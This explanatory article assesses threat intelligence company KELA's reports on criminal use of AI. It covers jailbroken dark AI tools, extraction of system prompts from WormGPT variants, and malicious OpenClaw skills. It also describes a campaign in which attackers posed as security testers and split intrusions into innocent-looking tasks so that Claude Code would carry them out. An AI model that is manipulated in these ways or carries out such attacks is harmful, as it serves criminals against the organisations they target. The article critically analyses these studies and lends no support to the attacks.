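# KELA's threat intelligence reports on AI use in cybercrime

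## What is KELA, and which of its reports deal with AI?

KELA is a threat intelligence company in Tel Aviv. Threat intelligence means collecting and analysing information about attackers, usually to sell it to organisations that want to defend themselves. KELA specialises in material from places where criminals talk and trade, such as closed forums, Telegram channels and markets for stolen data. Since 2025 it has published several reports on criminals' use of AI, covering what they say about AI models, which AI tools they sell one another and what they do with them. The press reported some of the figures, including a 200% rise in mentions of malicious AI tools during 2024, from KELA's *2025 AI Threat Report* (2025).

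### The company

Nir Barak, Yigal Naveh and Eran Shtauber founded KELA in 2009, according to the Israeli business newspaper Globes (2018). All three came from Unit 8200, the Israeli army's signals intelligence unit, or from the development units around it.

KELA took no outside investment for its first nine years. *Vector Capital Buys 25% Stake in Dark Web Monitoring Company KELA* (Ravet, 2018) reported that Vector Capital, a private equity firm in San Francisco, bought a quarter of the company at a valuation of $200 million, or $50 million for the stake. KELA had 80 employees at the time and described itself as profitable since its founding. Its current ownership is harder to establish. An undated page on Vector Capital's website describes the partnership in the present tense and mentions no sale.

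KELA now belongs to KELA Group. In a growth announcement in March 2026, KELA (2026) listed the group's other two businesses as ULTRARED, which looks for weak points in the systems a client exposes to the internet, and SLING, which assesses the risk that comes from a client's suppliers. David Carmiel has been KELA's chief executive since April 2021, when Barak moved up to chair the board, as KELA (2021) announced. (On KELA's *Who We Are* page he appears as "Davidi" Carmiel, co-founder. Globes did not count him among the founders in 2018.)

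KELA says its customers are large companies, banks, insurers, government agencies, police forces, and firms that run security for others. It published its 2026 cybercrime report under the name of its research team, the Cyber Intelligence Center.

### How KELA collects its material

Cybercrime forums are websites where criminals trade tools, stolen data and advice. Getting in usually requires special software or permission, so companies usually pay a specialist to check whether their passwords are for sale there. In 2018 KELA did this with a system called RaDark. Ravet said it automatically scanned selected hidden sources and immediately alerted clients when it found their data, such as an employee's password or a customer's email address.

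KELA keeps what it finds in a "data lake", one large store for many kinds of records. The store holds posts from the criminal underground, technical traces of attacks and data on internet traffic, according to KELA's *Prevent Breaches Before They Escalate with Proactive Cyber Threat Intelligence*. Analysts can search all of it for a nickname, a company or a word.

KELA's *The State of Cybercrime 2024* (2025) includes a case that illustrates the company's work. On 3 October 2024, KELA saw a seller called ProfessorKliq auctioning remote access to an American company's network. The advert didn't name the company but gave its revenue as $80 million, and bidding started at $700. KELA's analysts compared the seller's description with public information and concluded with high confidence which company it was. On 24 October, that company disclosed that Interlock ransomware had hit it two days earlier.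 KELA thinks someone from the ransomware group may have bought the access. The advert appeared 19 days before the attack, and clients hope to buy this kind of advance warning.

Much of KELA's data other than posts and adverts comes from infostealers, which are malware that copies passwords, cookies and other data from an infected computer. The developers rent the malware out. The data from each machine is saved as a log, and the logs usually end up on Telegram channels and criminal markets, where KELA gathers them. For 2024 KELA counted at least 4.3 million infected machines and more than 330 million stolen credentials, or about 77 per machine. Almost 40% of the machines held logins for sensitive company systems such as email or remote desktops, which is why businesses pay for this kind of monitoring.

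KELA also counted 3.9 billion credentials in lists that criminals compile from several sources and share. It believes most of these lists draw on infostealer logs as well. The same password may therefore be in both counts, and adding them would probably overstate how many credentials were stolen.

Besides passwords, a log can contain session cookies, which are small files that keep users logged in. Someone who steals one may be able to enter the account without a password. This matters for AI services as much as for banks, because an AI account can hold months of a user's conversations.

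KELA's data lake also keeps gaining logs from past infections. Its monthly chart of infections for 2024 drops towards the end of the year, but KELA cautions in a footnote that the drop may not be real. The chart counts infections by the date they occurred, and logs from the last months of a year keep arriving during the next one. By the time of the 2024 chart, October and November 2023 had risen to be among the three busiest months on record in the data lake. A KELA total therefore depends on the day it was taken and tends to undercount the most recent months.

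For the AI reports, KELA searches the same store differently. Its growth figures count mentions, which are appearances of a chosen keyword in the material KELA collects. A mention is weaker evidence than an infostealer log, because a log with working passwords shows that malware ran on somebody's computer, while a seller's post praising an AI tool shows only that somebody wrote the post. KELA's wording often reflects this, describing many tools as "allegedly" doing what the seller promises.

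### The reports

KELA's *Research* page lists five publications dated since the start of 2025 that deal with AI. Two are general surveys of cybercrime, *The State of Cybercrime 2024* and *The State of Cybercrime 2026* (2026). Two are entirely about AI, the *2025 AI Threat Report* and the *2026 AI Threat Landscape Report* (2026). The fifth, *OpenClaw or OpenFlaw?*, covers a single family of AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks on a computer rather than only answering questions.

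| Date | Report | Scope | Length |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 18 February 2025 | *The State of Cybercrime 2024* | Cybercrime in 2024; one of six main chapters is on AI | At least 38 pages, with the AI chapter from page 33 |
| 25 March 2025 | *2025 AI Threat Report* | Criminal use of AI in 2024 and early 2025 | 23 pages |
| 19 February 2026 | *OpenClaw or OpenFlaw?* | Security of OpenClaw agents | Not given on KELA's download page |
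| 29 April 2026 | *The State of Cybercrime 2026* | Cybercrime in 2025, including attacks that use AI | Not given on KELA's download page |
| 2 July 2026 | *2026 AI Threat Landscape Report* | AI agents and freely available models in attacks | Not given on KELA's download page |

The February 2025 survey has the title *The State of Cybercrime 2024* on its cover because it looks back on 2024. The next edition looks back on 2025 but is titled *The State of Cybercrime 2026*, so no edition has 2025 in its cover title. KELA's list now calls the February 2025 survey the 2025 report, and so does Carmiel in his message introducing the 2026 edition.

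The 2024 survey covers AI in only a few pages, in the last of its six chapters. The earlier chapters cover infostealers, ransomware, software vulnerabilities, politically motivated hackers and state-backed groups. The AI chapter describes ten security risks of large language models, then turns to criminals' discussions of vulnerable models and to stolen AI accounts.

A month later KELA published a report devoted to the subject, the *2025 AI Threat Report*. It opens with three pages on jailbreaking, which is getting an AI model to produce what its safety rules forbid. Three more cover what KELA calls dark AI tools, which are jailbroken versions of public AI products, or open models without safeguards, that people use for crime. WormGPT is the best known. The longest part, ten pages, covers phishing, the search for software flaws, malware, fraud and automated attacks, mostly through individual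 forum posts with screenshots. This part reports what KELA itself observed. The short part on state-backed hackers takes its cases from Google, OpenAI and Microsoft, and KELA adds little to them.

In the OpenClaw report, the AI system is the target. OpenClaw agents have deep access to the user's machine, so anyone who takes over an agent gets much of that access. KELA describes attackers actively exploiting a serious flaw that lets them run their own code after one click by the victim. It also reports 341 malicious add-ons in ClawHub, the marketplace for the agents' "skills", which was more than 10% of those audited.

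*The State of Cybercrime 2026* again covers cybercrime as a whole, but this time KELA featured AI prominently in its publicity. In the press release, *Cybercrime Hits Record Scale with 2.86 Billion Credentials Stolen in 2025* (2026), KELA blames a record surge partly on "malicious, autonomous AI". The record in the headline is hard to reconcile with the previous edition, which counted 3.9 billion credentials in credential lists alone. The two editions probably count different things, which is a reason to be careful when comparing KELA's totals from year to year.

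The July 2026 report also has two names: the title in the table, which comes from KELA's download page, and "2026 Mid-Year AI Threat Landscape report", which appears in *AI Threat Landscape Report*, a notice on the trade site Manufacturing.net. The report focuses on agents that carry out attacks, rather than the chatbots and forum products of 2025. KELA argues that criminals are moving from the leading companies' restricted models to self-hosted ones, which have public weights and run on the user's own machines, outside the developer's control. KELA uses "vibe hacking" to mean presenting a malicious goal to an AI agent as a routine, legitimate task, though other writers use the phrase more loosely. The report also covers the trade in stolen session cookies for AI services.

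KELA calls *The State of Cybercrime* its annual analysis, and the publication dates are consistent with that. Its two AI reports do not yet form a yearly series, as they came out fifteen months apart under different titles. The first compared all of 2024 with all of 2023, while the second includes counts for 2026 "so far". KELA had written about AI before these reports, with a report on deepfakes in August 2024 and a test of the Chinese model DeepSeek in January 2025. A version of KELA's home page with figures up to August 2026 features a report on the ransomware group Qilin in Japan but no newer report on AI.

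### AiFort and the commercial interest

KELA also sells protection against the problems it reports. Its product for AI, AiFort, tests the safety and security of AI applications by attacking them as a hostile user might, a practice called red teaming.

The *2025 AI Threat Report* directly promotes KELA's products. On page 21 it makes four recommendations, two of which name those products. It tells organisations worried about jailbreaks to "Try AiFort by KELA", and recommends the KELA platform, along with AiFort, to those that want to follow criminals' tactics. Links go to sign-up pages for a demonstration and a free trial. The other two recommendations are staff training and security software that uses AI. The last two pages are advertising. They list KELA's services, compare its customer rating with that of a rival, Recorded Future, and invite the reader to book a demo.

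KELA continued its marketing six days after publication with a blog post on the growing interest in jailbreaking and how defenders could keep up. In August 2025 it published an explainer on why red teaming matters. Both appear under "GenAI Security" in KELA's *Cyber Intelligence Hub*. The general surveys also include some marketing, though it is more discreet. In the infostealer chapter of *The State of Cybercrime 2024*, KELA advises readers to work with a threat intelligence provider that offers identity security, but doesn't mention that it is such a provider.

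The advertising pages list "GenAI Developers" among KELA's client groups. KELA doesn't name these clients, so readers can't tell whether a company whose model is discussed in the report is also paying KELA. The text shows no obvious favouritism. Both jailbreak posts that KELA describes in detail target OpenAI's models, the most prominent on the market. But KELA sells testing to AI developers and monitoring to other clients, so it benefits when readers believe that models are easy to misuse and that criminals are actively misusing them. In its March 2026 announcement, KELA told investors and customers that bookings had grown 101% in a year, which it attributed to "the escalating volume and speed of AI-powered adversaries".

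Most security companies have a similar commercial interest in the research they publish, and that does not make their findings false. It is a bigger concern for some of KELA's work than for the rest. If KELA warns a bank that an employee's password is for sale, the bank can check, and a supplier whose warnings kept turning out wrong would lose the contract. A count of how often criminals mention AI is harder to check, because a reader without access to KELA's data lake cannot run the search again, and no customer loses money if the count is too high.

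## What did KELA find criminals saying and selling?

KELA's *2025 AI Threat Report* describes two ways criminals had tried to use large language models over the previous year. Some tried to get past the safety rules of public chatbots such as ChatGPT. Others looked for dark AI tools, whose sellers promise a chatbot with no such rules. These routes, which KELA treats as separate, overlap a good deal because buyers of dark AI tools are often paying for someone else's jailbreak of a public model.

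### Where jailbreaks circulate

KELA found people sharing jailbreaks on BreachForums, an English-language cybercrime forum, and in dedicated groups on Telegram and Discord. New methods appeared as developers released new models. On 21 August 2024, for example, a BreachForums user posted a method that "allegedly" made ChatGPT answer any question. A Telegram user posted another and claimed to have tested it on OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. KELA doesn't report trying either method.

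A posted jailbreak may not work, or may soon stop working. Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026), in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime*, studied discussions of AI on cybercrime forums and found widespread frustration after late 2024. Users complained that working jailbreaks were hard to find and usually failed within about a week. Many then turned to downloadable models, where jailbreaks keep working because nobody updates the model. But those models were slower and generally much less useful.

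### The tools and their prices

KELA gives prices for four products.

| Product | Date in KELA's report | What the seller offered | Price |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| WormGPT | July 2023 | A "blackhat alternative" to commercial chatbots, built on the open model GPT-J | €100 to €5,000 |
| FraudGPT | July 2023 | A chatbot for fraud, including phishing pages and help with misusing stolen cards | $89 a month, or $199 for life |
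| EvilAI | Not given | A Telegram chatbot built on GPT-4 and Mistral's models, with extra training on malware and phishing pages | $10 to $60 |
| Voice-phishing bots | 16 March 2025 | Automatic calls to long lists of numbers, with an AI bot talking to whoever answers | From $2,000 |

KELA also names DarkGPT, WolfGPT and GhostGPT, without prices. It calls the trade "AI-as-a-Service", since customers typically pay for access by subscription.

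WormGPT's price range is wide because it covers both subscriptions and private installations. A subscription cost €60 to €100 a month or €550 a year, and a private installation cost about €5,000, according to Simonovich's *WormGPT Variants Powered by Grok and Mixtral* (2025), a study for the network security company Cato Networks.

Almost everything in the table's third column is a seller's claim. KELA doesn't report buying or testing any of the four products, and the only test of its own that it cites is on DeepSeek, a public model. It describes the products in hedged terms, saying that FraudGPT "allegedly could generate" a scam text message posing as Bank of America and that EvilAI's seller "claimed" to have written an infostealer with it. That seller also gave free access to anyone who advertised the bot on their own Telegram channel, so some of the praise for EvilAI may have been posted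 in exchange for access.

KELA has one report from a FraudGPT user who wasn't obviously selling it. On 10 November 2024, someone called Ghost06220 claimed to have used the tool to write scripts for a USB device that types commands into any computer it is plugged into. This is better evidence than an advert, but it is still only one anonymous person's claim.

### Five uses of AI

KELA gives examples from the forums for each of its five criminal uses of AI, but identifies no victim in any of them.

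For phishing, it describes a guide posted on the Russian-speaking forum Exploit on 7 January 2025. The guide's author explained how to imitate a chief executive's voice with AI and ask an employee for an urgent transfer. KELA doesn't report that anyone followed the guide.

The vulnerability example is weaker. On 16 February 2025, a forum user recommended DeepSeek for finding ways to exploit a flaw in Cacti, a network monitoring program. In *AI Jailbreaking Interest Surged 50% in 2024*, a KELA blog post promoting the report, Kishon (2025) wrote that KELA had observed criminals using DeepSeek "to exploit software vulnerabilities", but the report contains only the recommendation.

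KELA has firmer evidence on malware. One forum user showed ransomware code, and KELA accepts that he generated it with a freely downloadable model. KELA doesn't say whether the code worked or whether anyone used it in an attack.

KELA saw both buyers and sellers of deepfake tools for passing banks' identity checks on new customers, and says supply and demand were both high in 2024. This part of the report also describes a real-world deepfake case, taken from the press rather than the forums. In July 2024, someone imitated the voice of Ferrari's chief executive in a call to another Ferrari executive. The fraud failed when the executive grew suspicious and asked a personal question that only the real chief executive could answer.

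KELA's evidence is weakest for automated attacks. Moroccan Soldiers, a politically motivated hacking group, claimed that AI helped its network of hijacked machines get past defences while flooding websites with traffic. KELA also cites "DDoS Tornado", a script for the same kind of attack, but never explains what AI had to do with it. KELA includes password cracking in this category too, but only describes what machine learning could do and gives no actual case.

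### Criminals cheating criminals

KELA says demand for dark AI tools led to fake versions, and that "many turn out to be scams". Its main example comes from Kill Security, a ransomware group, which publicly accused several people of selling a fake WormGPT. The group mocked the seller as unskilled, warned others not to pay the $200 price and released the product's prompt for free. As alternatives, it suggested using FlowGPT (a website where people build and share customised chatbots), training a model of one's own or jailbreaking a public one.

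If Kill Security was right, the $200 bought little more than written instructions for someone else's chatbot. Kill Security is a ransomware group, not a neutral source, but researchers who tried to buy these tools also had trouble getting what they paid for. In *Malla*, Lin, Liao and colleagues (2024) identified 14 such services on criminal markets and forums in 2023. The team, from Indiana University Bloomington, paid for WormGPT, FraudGPT and a third tool, BLACKHATGPT. The sellers promised on their websites to email access automatically after payment, but nothing arrived. Forum users complained of the same experience with WormGPT, and some called FraudGPT a scam. The team did obtain nine of the other services.

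There are other reasons to doubt FraudGPT. In May 2024, SecurityWeek (2024) reported that the security company Trend Micro had found only one real criminal language model, WormGPT. It placed FraudGPT among services that made large claims but offered no demonstration. KELA names FraudGPT's seller as "canadiankingpin". Trend Micro's researchers found a seller called CanadianKingpin12, probably the same person, offering several near-identical chatbots in one post that disappeared after a week. Sancho and Ciancaglini, in *Surging Hype*, thought this looked like a scam.

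KELA mentions none of these doubts about FraudGPT. In 2026 the security company Rapid7 described FraudGPT as still on sale, by then as a simple wrapper around jailbroken commercial models. Most buyers used it for routine fraud, such as drafting phishing messages, rather than for complex malware. It is unclear whether the current sellers have any connection with the 2023 seller.

### What was inside the tools

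KELA says sellers had promoted WormGPT since July 2023, and writes about it in the present tense. KELA doesn't mention that the original WormGPT closed in August 2023.

Krebs on Security (2023), the investigative reporter Brian Krebs's site, interviewed WormGPT's maker, a 23-year-old Portuguese programmer who said about 200 customers had paid. He was already blocking some subjects, including ransomware and financial crime, and wanted people to see WormGPT as uncensored rather than criminal. He also admitted that it was no different from other uncensored models, or from ChatGPT with a jailbreak, apart from what he called a big dataset. The article appeared on 8 August 2023. According to Simonovich, WormGPT shut down the same day, and its makers blamed the publicity.

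WormGPT had been on general sale for about two months when it closed. Lin and colleagues traced $28,325 in cryptocurrency payments to its two addresses, the first on 20 July and the last on 12 September, five weeks after the closure. A WormGPT shopfront was still online in June 2024.

Kishon called WormGPT one of the most popular tools of 2024, but by then people were almost certainly looking for or buying something else under the same name. Ciancaglini and Sancho describe "countless copycat operations" in *An Update on the State of Criminal AI*, a Trend Micro report from January 2026. One website using the name claimed to have raised more than $3 million from 147 investors, a figure they treat with suspicion.

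Simonovich got access to two of the later versions, both advertised by their sellers on BreachForums. A user called xzin0vich announced one on 26 October 2024 and ran a Telegram channel for it with about 7,500 members. A user called keanu advertised the other on 25 February 2025. Simonovich extracted information from each chatbot about the model behind it, including its system prompt, the instructions an operator gives a model before the customer types anything. The output from keanu's chatbot mentioned Grok, a model made by Elon Musk's company xAI. The system prompt for xzin0vich's chatbot mentioned Mixtral, an open model from the French company Mistral AI.

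A chatbot's description of itself is not very reliable, since models sometimes get their own names wrong. The Mixtral finding is stronger because that chatbot also gave technical details that fit Mixtral's design. Both tools wrote phishing emails and password-stealing scripts on request, and CyberScoop's *Researchers say AI hacking tools sold online were powered by Grok, Mixtral* described them as largely uncensored, as their sellers had promised.

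Xanthorox is a clearer case because Google, whose model it used, could check the seller's claim. The seller charged $300 a month for what he said was an independent model on his own machines. Ciancaglini and Sancho analysed the service and concluded that it was probably passing customers' requests to mainstream models from companies such as Google. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) confirmed that Xanthorox ran on several commercial and third-party AI products, including Gemini. Google disabled the accounts it had linked to the service.

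Ciancaglini and Sancho found no home-made model running on criminals' own infrastructure at the end of 2025. They think this is because training a competitive model takes computing power, data and expertise that criminals lack, while jailbreaking an existing model gives them the benefit of billions of dollars of other people's research. Google also found that criminals struggle to develop their own models and rely on established ones.

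Most sellers appear to add little to existing AI models beyond a prompt, a payment page and perhaps some extra training. This is consistent with KELA's definition of a dark AI tool, which includes jailbroken public products. But KELA also uses the phrase "customized malicious AI tools", which could easily lead a reader to think that criminals are building their own AI.

The tools can also stop working because they rely on other companies' models. Lin and colleagues found that WolfGPT, Evil-GPT and DarkGPT stopped working when OpenAI retired two older models on 4 January 2024. More than a year later, KELA lists DarkGPT and WolfGPT as examples of the market without mentioning this, though other sellers may have reused the names. Simonovich made a similar point about the two WormGPTs in The Record's *Researchers say cybercriminals are using jailbroken AI tools from Mistral and xAI*. In principle,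 xAI can find and cut off a service that uses Grok, but criminals can run Mixtral on their own machines.

### Do the tools lower the skill barrier?

KELA's strongest claim about dark AI tools is that they "lower the cost and skill barrier" to cybercrime, so that inexperienced people can carry out attacks. Its evidence is what sellers promise and what the products are supposed to do, and it gives no example of a beginner who used one to carry out an attack.

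Other security companies agree with KELA, and some of them tested the products. Unit 42, the research team of Palo Alto Networks, tried "WormGPT 4", which went on sale around September 2025 for $50 a month or $220 for life. It produced a working script for encrypting files and a ransom note. The team also tested KawaiiGPT, a free tool that took less than five minutes to set up. Ciancaglini and Sancho say KawaiiGPT relies on DeepSeek, Gemini and other commercial models, though its makers present it as a custom model. Unit 42 concluded that such tools let even novices launch operations that once required expertise, and Ciancaglini and Sancho write that the barrier to entry "has collapsed".

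These tests show that some of the tools produce usable output, as Lin and colleagues had already found with several of the 2023 services. But the testers were professionals who knew what to ask for and could judge the answers, so the tests don't show that a beginner could carry out an attack with that output. A ransomware script is also of little use until the attacker is inside a network, and Unit 42 acknowledges that the user still has to break in.

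Hughes and colleagues looked for the beginners in 97,895 forum threads from November 2022 to December 2025, and closely read about 3,200 of them. They found no significant evidence of people successfully using dark AI tools to learn hacking or build working programs. Most of the discussion was requests for free access, speculation about the future and complaints that the code needed an expert to fix it. Discussion of these tools had declined since early 2024, although KELA's count of mentions roughly tripled that year.

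The researchers attribute this to a skill barrier that was already low. Long before ChatGPT, beginners could get ready-made scripts cheaply or for free, and these were often more useful than code from a chatbot. The people who gained most from AI could already program, and they mainly used ordinary chatbots for ordinary coding. This still held when the researchers added data up to July 2026. By then many forum users were coding with Anthropic's Claude, but newcomers still complained that they couldn't get anything useful out of AI without expertise.

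The study covers only forums that anyone can join, so it may miss closed groups and professional criminals. Someone with a profitable method also has good reason to keep quiet about it. Hughes and colleagues reply that forum members gain status and customers by showing off methods that work. If many beginners were succeeding, some would probably have said so.

KELA's claim is plausible on cost. Lin and colleagues compared prices of $5 to $199 for the AI services with $399 for one conventional piece of malware, but one product is weak evidence, and free scripts are cheaper than both. On skill, the claim is more convincing for fraud than for hacking. A model can write fluent English for a scammer who can't, and Hughes and colleagues found that AI had changed practice most in spam, bot accounts and romance scams. Google takes a middle position, saying that underground tools can help low-level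 criminals attack more often and more effectively, but that criminals have made no breakthroughs in developing AI tools.

Even when AI helps a beginner, most of the help comes from the underlying model, which the beginner may be able to use without paying for a dark AI tool. The safeguards on mainstream models therefore matter more than the number of products with names like WormGPT. Hughes and colleagues, who are otherwise critical of the AI industry, found "compelling evidence" that those safeguards were slowing novices down. That protection will weaken if models people can download and run themselves become good enough to replace the commercial ones.

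## What do the reports say about stolen AI accounts and attacks run by AI?

Criminals can use a mainstream model through somebody else's account instead of buying a dark AI tool or signing up in their own name. In *The State of Cybercrime 2024*, KELA reported a huge rise in stolen AI logins. By 2026 it was putting more emphasis on attacks that AI agents carry out largely by themselves. KELA collected the data on stolen logins itself, but its boldest claims about AI agents seem to be based on other companies' work.

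### Three million ChatGPT accounts

KELA counted 3 million compromised ChatGPT accounts in 2024, up from 154,000 in 2023. For Google's Gemini, the count rose from 12,000 to 174,000.

Infostealer logs list each stolen login with its website's address, so anyone who has the logs can count stolen ChatGPT accounts by searching for ChatGPT's address. The malware takes every login it finds, including those for the victim's bank and email, so the thief probably wasn't after ChatGPT in particular.

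The count is therefore weak evidence of how criminals use AI. It doesn't show that anyone logged in to the accounts or broke into OpenAI. KELA puts the figure in a chapter called "AI Abuse", but says only that the stolen accounts "can be used to further abuse LLMs".

The size of the rise is also hard to explain. ChatGPT gained many users in 2024, but its user base grew far less than twentyfold. KELA says infostealers infected 4.3 million machines that year, only slightly more than in 2023. Its figures imply about 4 stolen ChatGPT accounts for every 100 infected machines in 2023 and about 70 in 2024. One machine can hold several accounts, but 70 is still a lot for a service that most internet users had never tried.

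Part of the jump could be because KELA collected more data. The credential lists that criminals share also give a web address for each password, so KELA could search them in the same way. KELA doesn't say whether it included those lists in the 2024 count, but if it did and had fewer of them in 2023, the number would have risen even without new thefts.

KELA's table also dates ChatGPT's launch to November 2023, a year too late. A reader who trusts that date would think the 2023 count covered only two months and so find a large rise unsurprising. Google called Gemini "Bard" until February 2024, and KELA doesn't say whether its 2023 count for Gemini included logins saved under the old name. Stolen AI logins almost certainly did become more common in 2024, but the nearly twentyfold rise is probably due in part to how KELA counted.

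### Session cookies and memory files

In its July 2026 report, KELA said it had seen more than 49,700 active session cookies for AI platforms on dark-web markets. A working cookie lets the buyer skip even a second login check, such as a code sent to the owner's phone. Cookies expire, and KELA doesn't explain in its summary how it determined that these were still active. The number isn't comparable with the 3 million ChatGPT accounts, because that was a year's total of stolen logins, whether or not they still worked.

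The same summary says infostealers had infected more than 1 million machines in 2026 "so far". The figure is next to a warning that infostealers now also take chat histories, prompt libraries and AI memory files, but it appears to cover all infostealer infections. It is lower than the 2.67 million infections covered in KELA's 2025 midyear report, according to KELA's list of publications. More logs from early 2026 will keep arriving, but so far the figures don't show that infections are rising.

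The change in what infostealers take is more worrying. Rapid7's *Criminal AI-as-a-Service in 2026* (2026) lists what a company's AI accounts may contain, including source code, legal drafts, customer data and unreleased product plans. A thief who has copied months of conversations can sell them or threaten to publish them, even after the victim changes the password. The stolen material also helps with fraud, since a message that mentions a real project and the right colleague is much more convincing.

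Memory files are notes an AI assistant keeps about its user from one session to the next. Some assistants store them on the user's own computer, where malware can copy them. They can spare a thief from reading through many chats, because the assistant has already picked out what matters about the person and their work. Some chats may contain more passwords. In April 2026, KELA warned that employees were entering confidential data and credentials into AI tools their employers hadn't approved.

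Stolen access is also useful to criminals who have no interest in the owner. Rapid7 points out that a stolen API key, the code a program uses to call a model, lets them run a powerful model at the victim's expense without linking the requests to themselves.

### Are criminals moving to self-hosted models?

KELA says criminals are turning to self-hosted models, including DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi. Criminals have a motive to host models themselves, because no provider can then read their requests or close their accounts. The threat intelligence company Flashpoint also describes criminals running AI tools without safeguards on their own machines.

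The security company Check Point studied forum discussions for its *AI Threat Landscape Digest January-February 2026* (2026). It found that criminals of all skill levels were trying self-hosted models, but usually got worse results than with commercial ones. Forum members put the cost of self-hosting at $5,000 to $50,000, with 3 to 12 months of training. One seller of attack tools concluded that running a model locally was "more of a burden than something productive".

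Some of the disappointment may come from using old models, since a few of the users Check Point described had installed ones from 2023. But Check Point's view had changed little by July, when KELA's report came out. Check Point's *AI Security Report 2026* (2026) called self-hosting "more aspirational than practical" and said that criminals still most often abused commercial models, sometimes through stolen credentials.

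Leaked internal chats from The Gentlemen, a ransomware group, are better evidence than forum talk, because members writing to one another had less reason to exaggerate than sellers on a forum. The group supplies ransomware to other criminals for a share of the ransom. KELA's *Inside The Gentlemen Leak* (2026) attributes 328 claimed victims to it between 1 January and 13 May 2026, about a tenth of all those KELA tracked. In early May someone offered the chats for $10,000, and part of them leaked. The messages run from November 2025 to April 2026.

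KELA calls the group's use of AI "practical and selective". The administrator, zeta88, said he had built a control panel in three days using AI to write the code, but warned that people still had to understand and correct the output. Members discussed Qwen, DeepSeek and Kimi for coding and technical questions, and one recommended a version of Qwen that doesn't refuse any requests.

This supports KELA's claim about which models criminals like, but it lends less support to the claim about self-hosting, because anyone can use the same models through an ordinary website. The most ambitious idea in the chats did involve private hardware. A member called Protagor suggested renting computing power so that Qwen could search hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data for ways into other systems. Elsewhere in the chats he admitted, "I have no idea how to do that", according to Check Point Research's *Thus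 Spoke…The Gentlemen* (2026). KELA reports the suggestion but leaves out the admission.

Check Point Research found no sign that the group had carried out the plan. It described the group's attacks as "human-operated", with people getting in through exposed network equipment or stolen passwords, then working their way through the victim's systems with a large set of ordinary hacking tools. Check Point had only about 44 megabytes of a leak that appears to total 16 gigabytes, so the rest may show heavier use of AI. On the available evidence, though, one of the most active ransomware groups of 2026 was using AI mainly to help with programming.

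### How fast are the attacks?

KELA also says AI is cutting the time between the discovery of a software flaw and a working attack on it "from months to minutes", but its public summary gives no example or measurement. Sophos' *AI Security Report 2026* (2026) notes that CISA, the American cybersecurity agency, cut the deadline for patching the most dangerous flaws to three days in a June 2026 order. The shorter deadline fits the trend KELA describes, but it doesn't show that attacks typically follow within minutes of a flaw's discovery.

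KELA has also made one speed figure sound more typical than it is. On KELA's blog in April 2026, Carmiel wrote that "breakout times have collapsed to 27 seconds". Breakout time is how long an intruder takes to move from the first computer to another part of the network. KELA calls 27 seconds the "new baseline" and credits the figure to the security company CrowdStrike. But 27 seconds was the fastest case CrowdStrike saw, according to AAP's *How AI is helping criminals target more victims online*. The average was 29 minutes, which is still a large drop from 48 minutes in 2024 but gives a security team very different options than 27 seconds would.

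### Where does the 80% figure come from?

When KELA published *The State of Cybercrime 2026*, Carmiel described a shift to autonomous attacks "where over 80% of operations require minimal human oversight". The KELA press release doesn't specify which operations he meant or how they were counted. On the blog, he gave a different figure for a narrower group, writing that AI agents "orchestrate 90% of the intrusion lifecycle for elite groups".

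Both numbers closely match a single campaign, which Anthropic, the developer of Claude, had made public five months earlier. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a Chinese state-sponsored group that Anthropic calls GTG-1002. In September 2025 Anthropic found the group using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, against about 30 organisations, including technology companies and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful break-ins.

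The attackers' software divided each intrusion into small technical tasks and handed them to several copies of Claude. Claude mapped the victims' networks, looked for flaws, wrote code to exploit them and sorted the stolen data. Each task looked legitimate by itself, and the operators posed as security testers. KELA calls this "vibe hacking", a phrase Anthropic had used for an earlier case in which people directed the attack much more closely.

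Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. It based this estimate on the pace and volume of requests, which at times reached several operations per second. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, while a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results and approving the attack. People also chose the targets, authorised the use of stolen passwords and decided what data to take.

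Anthropic's figure is thus a share of the work within one campaign. Carmiel's wording turns it into a share of all operations, a much bigger claim that Anthropic's figure doesn't support. KELA may have other data behind the number, but it has given none in its public statements.

The figure needs some caution even for GTG-1002. Claude often overstated what it had found and sometimes invented results, such as passwords that didn't work, so the operators had to check its claims. Anthropic called this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack* reported that outside specialists also questioned how autonomous the operation had been.

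A broader set of cases makes 80% look unlikely as a general figure. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) covers 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. About 67% had used AI to prepare attacks, for example by writing malware. Only 6.5% had used it for lateral movement (working through a network after breaking in), which an agent running a whole network intrusion would normally have to do. The comparison is rough, because plenty of cybercrime doesn't involve lateral movement and Anthropic picked accounts with enough detail to study. Still, if most operations ran almost unattended, lateral movement should have turned up far more often.

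Rapid7 reached a similar conclusion in June 2026. It thought fully autonomous hacking was possible but wrote that attackers "are not embracing" autonomous systems "as expected". Most were using AI to speed up routine jobs such as writing phishing messages, fixing code and going through stolen files.

### Later evidence for KELA

KELA's claim about the direction of change has held up better than its percentage. In February 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group had not yet seen state-backed hackers gain any breakthrough capability from AI, but by May it was describing a move towards "industrial-scale" use of AI by attackers.

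Ordinary criminals had also begun to use AI agents during attacks. Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest March-April 2026* (2026) reported several criminal operations that relied on Claude Code for weeks at a time. In one, a single operator attacked nine Mexican government agencies and used AI to execute more than 5,000 commands, according to IT Voice's reprint of Check Point's findings.

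The strongest support came in September from Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). In most of the cyber operations it describes, AI carried out the attack directly or coordinated it. Anthropic found the GTG-1002 way of working in every class of attacker it investigated, from state services to lone individuals. A Russian espionage group, for instance, had agents test its malware against security products and rebuild it until it went undetected. People still chose the targets and reviewed the stolen data. Anthropic says it selected the most notable cases rather than typical ones, so the report doesn't show that AI carries out or coordinates most cybercrime. In the same month, Recorded Future (2026) judged that AI-enabled attacks had become more visible in the first half of the year but mostly added to established methods.

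Rapid7 and Anthropic may disagree partly because they look in different places. Rapid7 studied a market, while Anthropic can see what attackers ask Claude to do. Check Point Research noted that the most capable users of AI leave few traces on open forums, so KELA may miss them too.

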